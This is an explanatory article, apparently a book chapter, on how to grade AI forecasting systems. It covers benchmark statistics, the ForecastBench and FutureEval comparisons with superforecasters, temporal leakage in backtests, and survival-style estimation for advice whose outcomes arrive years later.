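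The grader needs even more questions when the questions are correlated. Ten questions about one war or one central bank may all depend on the same event, and an adviser who predicts that event correctly gets ten good scores for one good judgment. If questions come in groups of *m* and the score differences within a group have correlation *r*, the grader needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many questions. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.7 times as many, or about 11,600. ForecastBench takes up to eight forecasts on each question it builds from a data series, and eight forecasts about one share price provide much less evidence than eight about unrelated things. One remedy is to treat each group as a single unit when calculating uncertainty.

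Testing many advisers at once creates false winners. If 527 advisers were all exactly as good as the baseline, a test with a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring any one of them better would produce about 13 false winners. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) said of AI entrants that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

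The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false winners among the winners a grader declares. It ranks the tests by *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if there were no true difference. With 527 tests, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, to count on its own, the second smallest below twice that, and so on. A simpler protection is to choose the best performer on one set of questions and test it on another.

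### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Each round of the benchmark has 500 questions about future events, half market questions and half generated from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. Entrants may use search tools and combine several models. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, retrieves recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

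Cassi's one-sided *p*-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would be unsurprising if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The *p*-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel events. The institute cautioned that the intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with Cassi matching the superforecasters than with Cassi outperforming them.

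This came sooner than many people had predicted. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected it to do so by 2030, though in July AI only matched the benchmark.

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026). It pointed out that the human baseline was a snapshot from July 2024, when individuals worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and the company cited randomised research from an earlier project in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really dataset questions.

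The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about teamwork is sound. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median of 39 people who forecast once, which is not what a client gets by hiring a team of superforecasters. The age of the baseline is a weaker objection than it seems, because it is unclear which side the old baseline favors. On market questions, the benchmark compares the superforecasters' edge over 2024 prices with an AI system's edge over recent ones. This favors the superforecasters if markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in them, and favors the AI systems if markets have become less accurate.

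The institute agrees that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment doubts that another single round would settle much and prefers continuously updated forecasts on questions that decision-makers choose.

### Entrants who copy the market price

On the market questions, entrants on the main leaderboard can see the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, so an AI system could get a respectable score by simply submitting that price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

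Dominus calculated that, in August 2026, a forecaster who always submitted the displayed price would have had an index of 70.93 on market questions. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points above that and Cassi 5.67, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below it. For most entrants, then, the market score mainly shows that they had access to a good forecast made by other people.

A comparison using the benchmark's own models supports this reading. The organisers run these models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. The median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, the latter barely better than forecasting 50 per cent on every question. The models given the price would still have done better by repeating it unchanged, so their own reasoning made the forecast slightly worse. However, these are simple baseline runs, and the specialised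 systems at the top of the board have no matching run without the price.

Dominus tested each of 527 entries against the price that entry could see. After correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two were significantly better, Cassi by 0.0220 Brier points (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (*p* = 0.017). Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the beginning. It is less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention in July by ranking high on much the same data, so its uncorrected value is still affected by selection. The analysis also treats questions as independent, and the superforecasters' result depends on only 57 questions,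 all from one day in 2024. The upper end of their interval is −0.0016, so if a few events affected several of these questions, the interval could widen enough to include zero.

None of this contradicts the institute's claim, because an AI system can match superforecasters without beating the market. The superforecasters could also see the market price, and one wrote in their notes that the market's 36 per cent was "about right". A close match with the price does not prove that the system copied it, since two good forecasters of the same event should give similar numbers. Even if the system did consult the market, that is a sensible use of evidence. A client needs to know how much the system adds to a price anyone can read for free, and most questions of practical interest have no market to consult.

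Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* backtest in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions, from November 2024 onwards, that had already been made. The AI system matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. According to the company, Superforecasters beat the market and kept their forecast at 100 per cent before the September 2025 cut, while the market was in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test can cover no more than about fourteen. Raising a forecast from 92 to 100 per cent also improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 when the event happens.

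Some AI developers claim to beat markets with real money. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that the portfolio of FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had gained 6 per cent since June on an initial $100,000 at the exchange Kalshi. It also reported that a developer at another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These gains are compatible with Dominus's result, because a trader can choose to bet only on questions where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores entrants on every question. But the gains are weak evidence of skill. Six per cent over one summer could easily be luck, and the $1.94 million was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is one of the most extreme results among a very large number of accounts.

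### Professionals against bots in FutureEval

FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments, avoids both the old human baseline and the visible price. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same new questions as the AI systems ("bots") during the same season, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. It picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a lucky run on the shared ones can't get a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

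Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, multiplied by 100, and higher is better. A head-to-head score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means the bot team gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did (0.41 instead of 0.50, say). Averaged over the shared questions, the results so far are:

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
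|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (derived from the *p*-value) |

The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be explained by luck in the questions, since the two intervals are far apart. Good Judgment's July 2026 statement that the professionals had led every one of these contests "by a large margin" fits the 2024 and 2025 seasons fairly well, but not the 2026 results.

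Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead of 0.26 points. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in more than nine seasons out of ten. It would be a mistake to read 0.935 as a 93.5 per cent probability that they are equally good. The *p*-value and the gap together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data fit a professional lead of six points nearly as well as they fit a bot lead of the same size. The spring result was more precise, with a standard error of 1.8 on 99 questions, even though its average was further from zero. (The *p*-value for spring was 0.247, but from a one-sided test. The two-sided equivalent is about 0.49.)

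Metaculus said the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". At the spread seen that season, confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, and confirming one of 0.26 points would take about 38,000. Tournaments of this size were too small to detect such gaps, so failing to detect them is little evidence that they don't exist.

To show that two advisers are equally good, a grader has to decide beforehand how large a gap would be too small to matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that margin. With a margin of five points, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail. With a margin of three, both would fail. Cassi's *p*-value of 0.41 on ForecastBench likewise doesn't prove parity, though the institute was right to call it consistent with parity.

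The averages also hide differences that matter when choosing an adviser. The professionals scored better on 64 per cent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bot team was behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numeric ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. A client who uses one AI system also does not get the ten-bot team's forecasts. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals in spring, and nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. By summer, Wilson reports, only four of the ten did. Adding more bots does not solve the problem, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

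### The September 2026 Metaculus Cup

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times. Hundreds of entrants had forecast such things as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. One man in Texas built the winning system, and he estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

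The Cup is a weaker test of the best humans than FutureEval because anyone can enter, so the entrants are not necessarily the strongest forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) says the Cup has about fifty questions and that every such contest involves "a heavy dose of luck". It treats the previous Cup, in which humans took the top two places and an AI system came third, as a statistical tie. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens such results to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen, whose AI system came third in that Cup.

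Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain three places out of five. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems made up a tenth of the field and were no better than the other entrants. They would then take three or more of the top five places in fewer than one Cup in a hundred. That calculation treats the systems as independent, which they probably aren't, because many use the same underlying models and the same news. If one does well in a season, the others are likely to do well too. So the result is decent evidence that AI systems now do better than the typical Cup entrant, but poor evidence that they do better than the best professionals.

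The scoring may also have helped the AI entrants, because it gave the most credit for being close to the truth for longest, which rewards anyone who can update every forecast whenever news arrives. That ability is useful to a client who wants a running estimate, but not to one who needs a single forecast before signing a contract. The questions also resolved within about four months, so the Cup provides little evidence about advice whose results take years.

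These contests mostly test forecasts of what will happen, but people who ask for advice usually want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article thought AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute was working on a better measure. For the firm deciding whether to sell heat pumps abroad, an AI system's rank in the Metaculus Cup is therefore better evidence that its forecast of national sales is reliable than that its recommendation to enter the market is sound.

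## Testing on past events instead of waiting

The organisers of those contests had to wait months for their questions to resolve, but a developer comparing two versions of a model wants an answer within a week. The usual shortcut is a backtest, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened as if they were still in the future.

Suppose the heat-pump maker wants to know in January 2027 how far it can trust an AI system's forecasts of the market. It could run a backtest in four steps:

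1. Choose an as-of date, after which the model is supposed to know nothing, such as 1 March 2026.
2. Pick a model whose training data end before that date, and limit its search tools to material published by then.
3. Ask for probabilities on questions that were open on 1 March 2026 and have since resolved, such as whether the statistics office would report more than 30,000 heat-pump installations for the second quarter.
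4. Score the answers the same afternoon.

The firm can grade hundreds of forecasts this way in a day, then repeat the test with another model or another as-of date. Using several dates helps with correlated questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which would affect many questions in a backtest starting just before it, whereas its result would already be known in one starting the following year.

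People make poor subjects for a backtest because they remember roughly how past events turned out. A language model learns nothing about events after its training cutoff unless somebody retrains it or connects it to a search engine. This advantage disappears if the as-of date is earlier than the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites research finding that telling the model to ignore what it has learned does not solve the problem.

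Temporal leakage means that information from after the as-of date reaches the model. It can come from the training data, the search tools or the choice of questions.

### Outcomes in the training data

A model tested on a past event may have read how it turned out. Setting the as-of date after the model's published cutoff should prevent this, but Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the model saw nothing later. The published date may cover only the main training run, and data on users' preferences collected afterwards may contain a little information about later events.

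Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a documented cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it had no information about a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct city and date, 15 November. Officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove leakage, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit and the model could have guessed the day.

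The instructions that a company attaches to its model can also include information from after the model's cutoff. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

The model's release date is a safer as-of date than its published cutoff, because weights unchanged since release can't contain later events. But using the release date shortens the period that test forecasts can cover. A model released in March and tested in September can only be graded on forecasts up to six months ahead. Paleka and colleagues found that this period was shrinking because developers were releasing models sooner after the cutoff and replacing them faster. It may disappear if developers start updating their models continuously.

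### Search results that carry later knowledge

Most forecasting systems search the web, and a tester can restrict the search to pages dated before the as-of date. Paleka and colleagues tried this with Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. They limited the search to January–September 2024, but one result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize. Publishers often update a page without changing its date, and an old article may appear beside new comments or headlines.

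A tester can filter out pages that mention later events, but this may make the test too easy. Suppose an article predicted the wrong winner of an election, and the publisher later added the result. The filter removes the whole article, including the prediction that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

Even a correctly dated page can leak later information through its rank in search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 and found an article about the Electoral College near the top, although few people linked that date with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. The search engine was recent, and its ranking probably reflected what people had since come to care about. They present these cases as strong suspicions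 because nobody can rerun the 2018 version to check.

The safest remedy is to search a saved archive with a simple word-matching method or a ranking model from the period. This probably finds worse material than a modern search engine, so the backtest may understate the system's ability. Databases of figures can also contain later revisions. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the numbers that investors saw at the time. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends using only documents that were available when the decision was due, with an embargo to exclude commentary written after the event.

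### Questions that reveal their own answers

In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would reach 100. She died in 2022, so a tester in 2025 might include the question in a backtest. But as Paleka and colleagues point out, a model can deduce the answer if it has the date of the test. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be known in 2025 is no.

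Using only questions that have already resolved often gives away some of the answers. One dataset, whose collection period ended in early 2024, asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The question could have resolved by then only as yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10 per cent of those in another were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. Testers can avoid this by including a question only if they could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the day of the test.

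A related problem is that questions written afterwards from news reports can hint at their answers. One asked whether somebody would find a body in a bin on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought of asking this beforehand, so the question suggests that it happened. To see how much such clues helped, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the same dataset and gave it no news. It reached up to 80 per cent accuracy on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25 per cent. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and a similar platform, Manifold, it got only 55 and 59 per cent, against 50 for guessing.

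Writing questions from the news also leaves out some that would have been sensible to ask earlier. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a question writer working from later articles won't ask about its revenue that autumn. An adviser asked that question in 2024 would have got it badly wrong if they expected the company to survive.

Paleka and colleagues don't claim to prove that any of these faults inflated a published result. A model may fail to notice a clue, or may not have learned an outcome that was in its training data. A tester therefore needs a way to measure how much leakage improved the score.

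### Why clean models fail the usual check

The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, it may have memorised their outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tried this kind of comparison on five leading models, using questions from the prediction-market half of ForecastBench. They included only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so memorisation was impossible if the published cutoffs were right. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how much its Brier score improved on the crowd's in each.

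Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, meaning that a model's training data legitimately contains more information about times near its cutoff. Data that runs up to April includes a lot about the candidates in a May election but nothing about who will be standing a year later. Someone who found the same gap between events before and after a training cutoff could easily mistake recency for leakage.

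The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but its questions covered March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted the other four models to the same months, their gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.015. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The length of the period therefore seems to explain most of the difference between models. However, the smaller samples left wide margins of error, so the true gaps could still have been about 0.04.

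Collecting more scores wouldn't separate leakage from recency. Let *m* be the model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff, *m*₀ the score it would have had without leakage, and *L* the improvement due to leakage. Then

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*,

and the backtest reveals only *m*. Suppose a model scores 0.15 on questions from before the cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. At least three explanations fit.

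| Explanation | Score without leakage, before the cutoff | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The model legitimately knew more about the earlier period | 0.15 | 0 |
| It was equally good in both periods but had memorised some outcomes | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The earlier questions were harder for it, and it had memorised more | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Another thousand questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but wouldn't help show which of these explanations is right. Equal scores don't rule out leakage either. If the model scores 0.20 in both periods, leakage could have improved the earlier score from 0.25 to 0.20.

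Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, *L* could be anything from zero to 1 − *m*, which is 0.85 in this example. The range is wide because they allow the model's score without leakage to be as bad as 1, the worst possible. A tester could reasonably assume the model would have done no worse than answering 50 per cent every time, which scores 0.25. This assumption cuts the maximum leakage to 0.10 but leaves all three explanations in the table possible.

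### How much a faint memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie also work out how much leakage improves a Brier score. Let *p* be the forecast the model would have made without leakage, and let *y* be the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The clean Brier score is *b*₀ = (*p* − *y*)². Suppose leakage moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome, so that the model reports (1 − *w*)*p* + *wy*. Its error is then

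(1 − *w*)*p* + *wy* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*p* − *y*),

and its Brier score is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The saving is

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀·*w*(2 − *w*).

If the clean score is 0.20 and leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, the score falls by 0.20 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.15, to a reported 0.05. That is three-quarters of the improvement that would come from knowing the answer. Moving the forecast 30 per cent of the way gives 51 per cent of that improvement.

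Leakage of this kind is hard to spot in a single answer. If it moves a forecast halfway to the correct answer, a model that would have given 55 per cent to an event that happened gives about 78 per cent, which looks like good judgment. Leakage also improves scores much more on surprises. The same halfway shift reduces the squared error by only 0.0075 if the model would have given the event 90 per cent, but by 0.48 if it would have given 20 per cent. A backtest with a few memorised surprises can therefore be more misleading than one with many memorised events that were easy to predict.

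Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately training a model on outcomes. They trained two instances of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same general text and on artificial news articles about 988 resolved questions. Only one instance's articles stated the outcomes. Each question had between 0 and 64 copies of its article, assigned at random. One copy stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04 and 64 copies by 0.063. Questions with no articles showed no improvement.

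With 64 copies, the improvement rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the benefit on the hardest questions, apparently because the model moved less towards outcomes it had given low probabilities. The experiment used one model and added the articles in a short extra round of training, so the size of the improvement may be different with ordinary training data.

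### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Measuring leakage in a real model requires information from outside the backtest, such as the date of the model's training cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from its training data, but memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. If its Brier score is 0.14 just before the cutoff and 0.19 just after, the jump of 0.05 is an estimate of leakage at that point. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

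The method assumes that the tester knows the cutoff and that nothing else, such as the difficulty of the questions, changes abruptly there. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff, while a backtest may go back years. Correcting the whole score means guessing how the model would have done on the older questions without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with GPT-4o on coding problems, the correction to its success rate ranged from −17.5 to +17.2 percentage points depending on the model version and the fitted curve, so they reported only the jump at the cutoff.

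The jump can also be too large or too small. In the experiment with the planted articles, it was 0.052, about twice the average benefit of 0.024 on the questions with articles. About 83 per cent of the planted outcomes were no, so the model had also learned to lean towards no. This hurt its forecasts after the cutoff, which made the jump larger. In real training data, reports on the last few weeks before the cutoff may be scarce, which would make the jump too small. A lawsuit that was nearly decided before the cutoff and resolved just after it would have the same effect.

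Zhang and Stadie first tried the method on coding problems with known publication dates, where earlier work had documented leakage. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 percentage points higher on problems published just before its October 2023 cutoff than on those published just after. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar gap of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found no significant gap for either model at any of the other dates they tried.

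On forecasting questions, they compared four models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) with two models with later cutoffs, and found no significant jump at any of the four models' cutoffs. They then compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts from earlier OpenAI models, which could not contain leakage because they were submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over these forecasts fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95 per cent interval 0.057 to 0.124).

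This is fairly good evidence that some outcomes leaked into GPT-5.5's training data, but poor evidence of how much they helped the model. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and similar tests at dates where no model had a cutoff found jumps as large as 0.048. Zhang and Stadie present the result as a sign of contamination and say they are not making an accusation.

### Comparing with a clean model

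Another way to estimate leakage is to compare the model under test with one that cannot have memorised any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.08, from 0.12 on questions resolved before its training cutoff to 0.20 on questions resolved after it. On the same questions, the comparison model's score worsens by 0.03, from 0.19 to 0.22. If recency and changes in the questions account for 0.03 in both models, the remaining 0.05 is leakage, and the tested model's corrected score is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. This method, known as difference-in-differences, can correct the score for the whole period before the cutoff.

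The clean model need not be as good as the tested one, but the comparison works only if, without leakage, the two models' scores would change by the same amount over time. This condition is hard to meet because a clean model's training ended longer before all the events, so its knowledge may go out of date at a different rate. Zhang and Stadie estimated leakage in Qwen3.5 at 0.020 when they compared it with GPT-5, and at 0.055 when they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a poor match because it is much older and weaker. Neither estimate was significantly different from zero.

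GPT-5 was chosen beforehand for the comparison because it performed similarly to Qwen3.5 on questions that were clean for both models. All five models tested had done better before the assumed cutoff than after it, by 0.006 to 0.060. After the comparison with GPT-5, the estimates ranged from −0.034 to 0.020, and none was significantly above zero.

That result is evidence only against large amounts of leakage. The test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting leakage only if it was at least 0.046 for the most precisely measured model and 0.098 for Qwen3.5. Superforecasters beat the market price on ForecastBench by only 0.017, so leakage that the test missed could still be large enough to change which adviser ranks first. Qwen3.5's exact cutoff is also unknown, and the date that Zhang and Stadie used probably fell within its training period. If so, the test would have missed any leakage that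 was equal on both sides of that date.

They also asked the same question in several wordings and looked for statistical traces of the outcome in the answers. This method detected some of the planted leakage, but on real data the result depended on how they corrected the model's overconfidence, so they do not recommend it for estimating the size of a leak.

### Reporting a backtest

A reader can judge a backtest much better if the tester does the following:

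1. State the as-of date, the model version, its published cutoff and release date, and any instructions attached to it. If there were several as-of dates, report them all.
2. Say who wrote the questions and when. Remove any whose answer follows from the fact that it has already resolved, and see how well a small model without news does on the rest.
3. Save every page the search tools returned and check a sample by hand for later information. Run the model without search as well, to see how much its score depends on those pages.
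4. Give the score of a forecast made at the time, such as the market price on the as-of date, for the same questions.
5. Where questions resolved before the cutoff or soon after it, estimate leakage from a jump or a clean model and state the assumptions. Repeat the estimate with the cutoff moved by a month or two.
6. Correct the overall score only if the method covers the whole period. If the test finds no leakage, report the smallest amount it was likely to detect.

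Zhang and Stadie themselves prefer live questions where waiting is feasible, because an outcome that doesn't exist yet can't leak. Contests such as ForecastBench and FutureEval use live questions for this reason. A tester has little choice but to use them if the system relies on a search engine that can't be restricted reliably, or if the developer keeps updating the model. Only live questions can convincingly show that one adviser beats another by 0.01 or 0.02, since undetected leakage could easily have a larger effect. A buyer should also insist on them when the seller ran the backtest, because a seller who already knows the outcomes can try many sets of questions and publish the best result.

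Backtests are least useful for advice that takes many years to prove right or wrong. To grade a ten-year forecast in 2026, the tester would need an as-of date in 2016, but the training data of today's leading models extends years beyond that. A model trained only on text from before 2016 would avoid the leakage, but testers could learn little from its score about the model that people now want to consult.

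## Choosing when to grade if the outcome is years away

When the outcome of advice is years away and the advice can't be backtested, a grader can either wait for the outcome or grade on evidence that arrives sooner. Waiting gives a more trustworthy grade, but in many subjects the model will be out of date before the outcome is known.

### How long outcomes take and how long models last

Election forecasts are among the quicker ones to grade. If someone asks an AI six months before polling day which party will win, its answer can be graded in six months.

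Lawsuits take longer to resolve. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* gives a median of 15.6 months for the 355,243 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025. Only 1,462 of those cases, about 0.4 per cent, ended during a trial. If a client is told "you would win at trial", only a trial can show whether that was right, and U.S. Courts' *Time Intervals from Filing Date to Beginning Date for Completed Civil Trials* gives a median of 34.8 months from filing to the start of trial. The wait for trial also varied less in earlier years. In U.S. Courts' *National Judicial Caseload Profile*, the median for all civil cases rose from 7.8 to 23.9 months in a single year, while the median wait for trial fell from 35.4 to 33.1 months.

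Under its accelerated approval programme, the US Food and Drug Administration lets companies sell some drugs based on an early measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, if they later run a trial to confirm the benefit. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 166 of these approvals for cancer from 1992 to 2022. The median time was 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

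The results of a corporate strategy can easily take as long to arrive. The heat-pump maker that received its memo in January 2027 won't have the accounts needed to grade it until early 2030.

The leading AI models change much faster. Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models had led since then by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none had lasted 100 days. At one new leader every seven weeks, the waits compare like this:

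| Question | Wait | New leaders in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Who will win an election six months away? | 6 months | 4 |
| Will a US federal civil claim succeed at trial? | 34.8 months to the start of the trial | 22 |
| Will a cancer drug earn regular approval? | 3.1 years | 23 |
| Will entering the market earn €30 million? | about 38 months | 24 |

Customers often keep a model for months after a better one takes first place, and Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. But a firm that kept each model for a full year would still be using its fourth by the time the heat-pump accounts came out.

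### What an old model's record says about its successor

In forecasting, old records have recently underestimated newer AI models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. Their Brier scores appeared to beat the human crowd's but were still significantly worse than a group of experts'. A year earlier, models had struggled to come close to the crowd. The experts' lead also seems to have shrunk since the study, judging by the 2026 FutureEval seasons.

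A new model may be better than its predecessor at some tasks and worse at others. For example, it could forecast sales more accurately but be quicker to recommend surgery. The old model's record gives a starting estimate for the new one, and the grader has to decide how much the two could differ.

Suppose an old model's advice failed in 10 per cent of 1,000 cases. The standard error of that figure is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Suppose also that failure rates have typically moved by 4 points, up or down, from one version to the next. The uncertainty about the successor's rate is then

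√(0.95² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 points.

Ten times as many old cases would reduce this only to 4.0, because nearly all of it comes from the change of model. Fifty-three graded outcomes from the new model would be as informative as the thousand from the old one. A grader with a long record of an old model should therefore put little effort into extending that record and start collecting the new model's outcomes at once.

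The grader can still use other parts of the old record to see how often clients in this line of business fail regardless of the advice they get, how late the failures tend to come, and which early signs preceded them. Before retiring the old model, the grader can also give both models the same live questions for a few months and compare them directly on the ones that resolve quickly.

### Cases that are still open

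Whenever the grader counts the outcomes, some of the advice will be too recent to judge. Suppose a firm wants to know how often an AI system's recommendations fail within 24 months, and it has 1,000 of them on file.

| Time since the recommendation | Recommendations | Failed in months 1–6 | Failed in months 7–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 600 | 18 | 58 |
| 6 months | 400 | 12 | not yet known |

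Dividing the 88 failures by all 1,000 recommendations gives 8.8 per cent, which is too low because it counts the 388 recent recommendations that haven't failed yet as successes. Leaving those 388 out gives 88/612, or 14.4 per cent, which is too high because it still includes the twelve recent recommendations that have already failed.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, counts each recommendation only for as long as the grader has followed it. All 1,000 were under observation for the first six months and 30 failed, so 970/1,000 survived. After that only 582 were still under observation, and 58 of them failed, so 524/582 survived. The chance of lasting the full 24 months is the product:

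0.970 × 0.900 = 0.873,

which makes the failure rate 12.7 per cent. (With more varied follow-up times, the method repeats this multiplication at every date on which something fails.)

The 400 recent cases make this estimate only a little more precise. The standard error is 1.3 points with them and 1.4 without, because most failures come after month six and the recent cases contain no information about that period.

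The withdrawal rate for cancer drug approvals also depends on how open cases are counted. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports that the FDA had withdrawn 31 of 167 approvals by August 2024, or 19 per cent. Leaving out the 34 that the FDA had not yet settled raises the rate to 23 per cent.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the cases the grader stopped following would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the cases still under observation. For the estimate to hold in the example, the 388 recent recommendations must have the same one-in-ten chance of failing in months 7 to 24 as the older ones had. This could be wrong if the firm has since switched models or taken on riskier clients, or if a recession has begun. If the recent cases fail at twice the older rate, the overall failure rate is 16.5 per cent, and if they fail at half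 the older rate, it is 10.7 per cent. With no assumption about the recent cases, the overall rate could be anything from 8.8 per cent, if none of the 388 fails, to 47.6 per cent, if they all do. A grader should publish a range like this with the estimate.

The assumption is false for cancer drugs. Among the approvals that the FDA converted, Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a proven survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years to convert, compared with 3.70 years for the rest. The better drugs therefore tend to leave the pool of open cases first, and anyone who expects the remaining drugs to do as well as the early successes will overestimate them.

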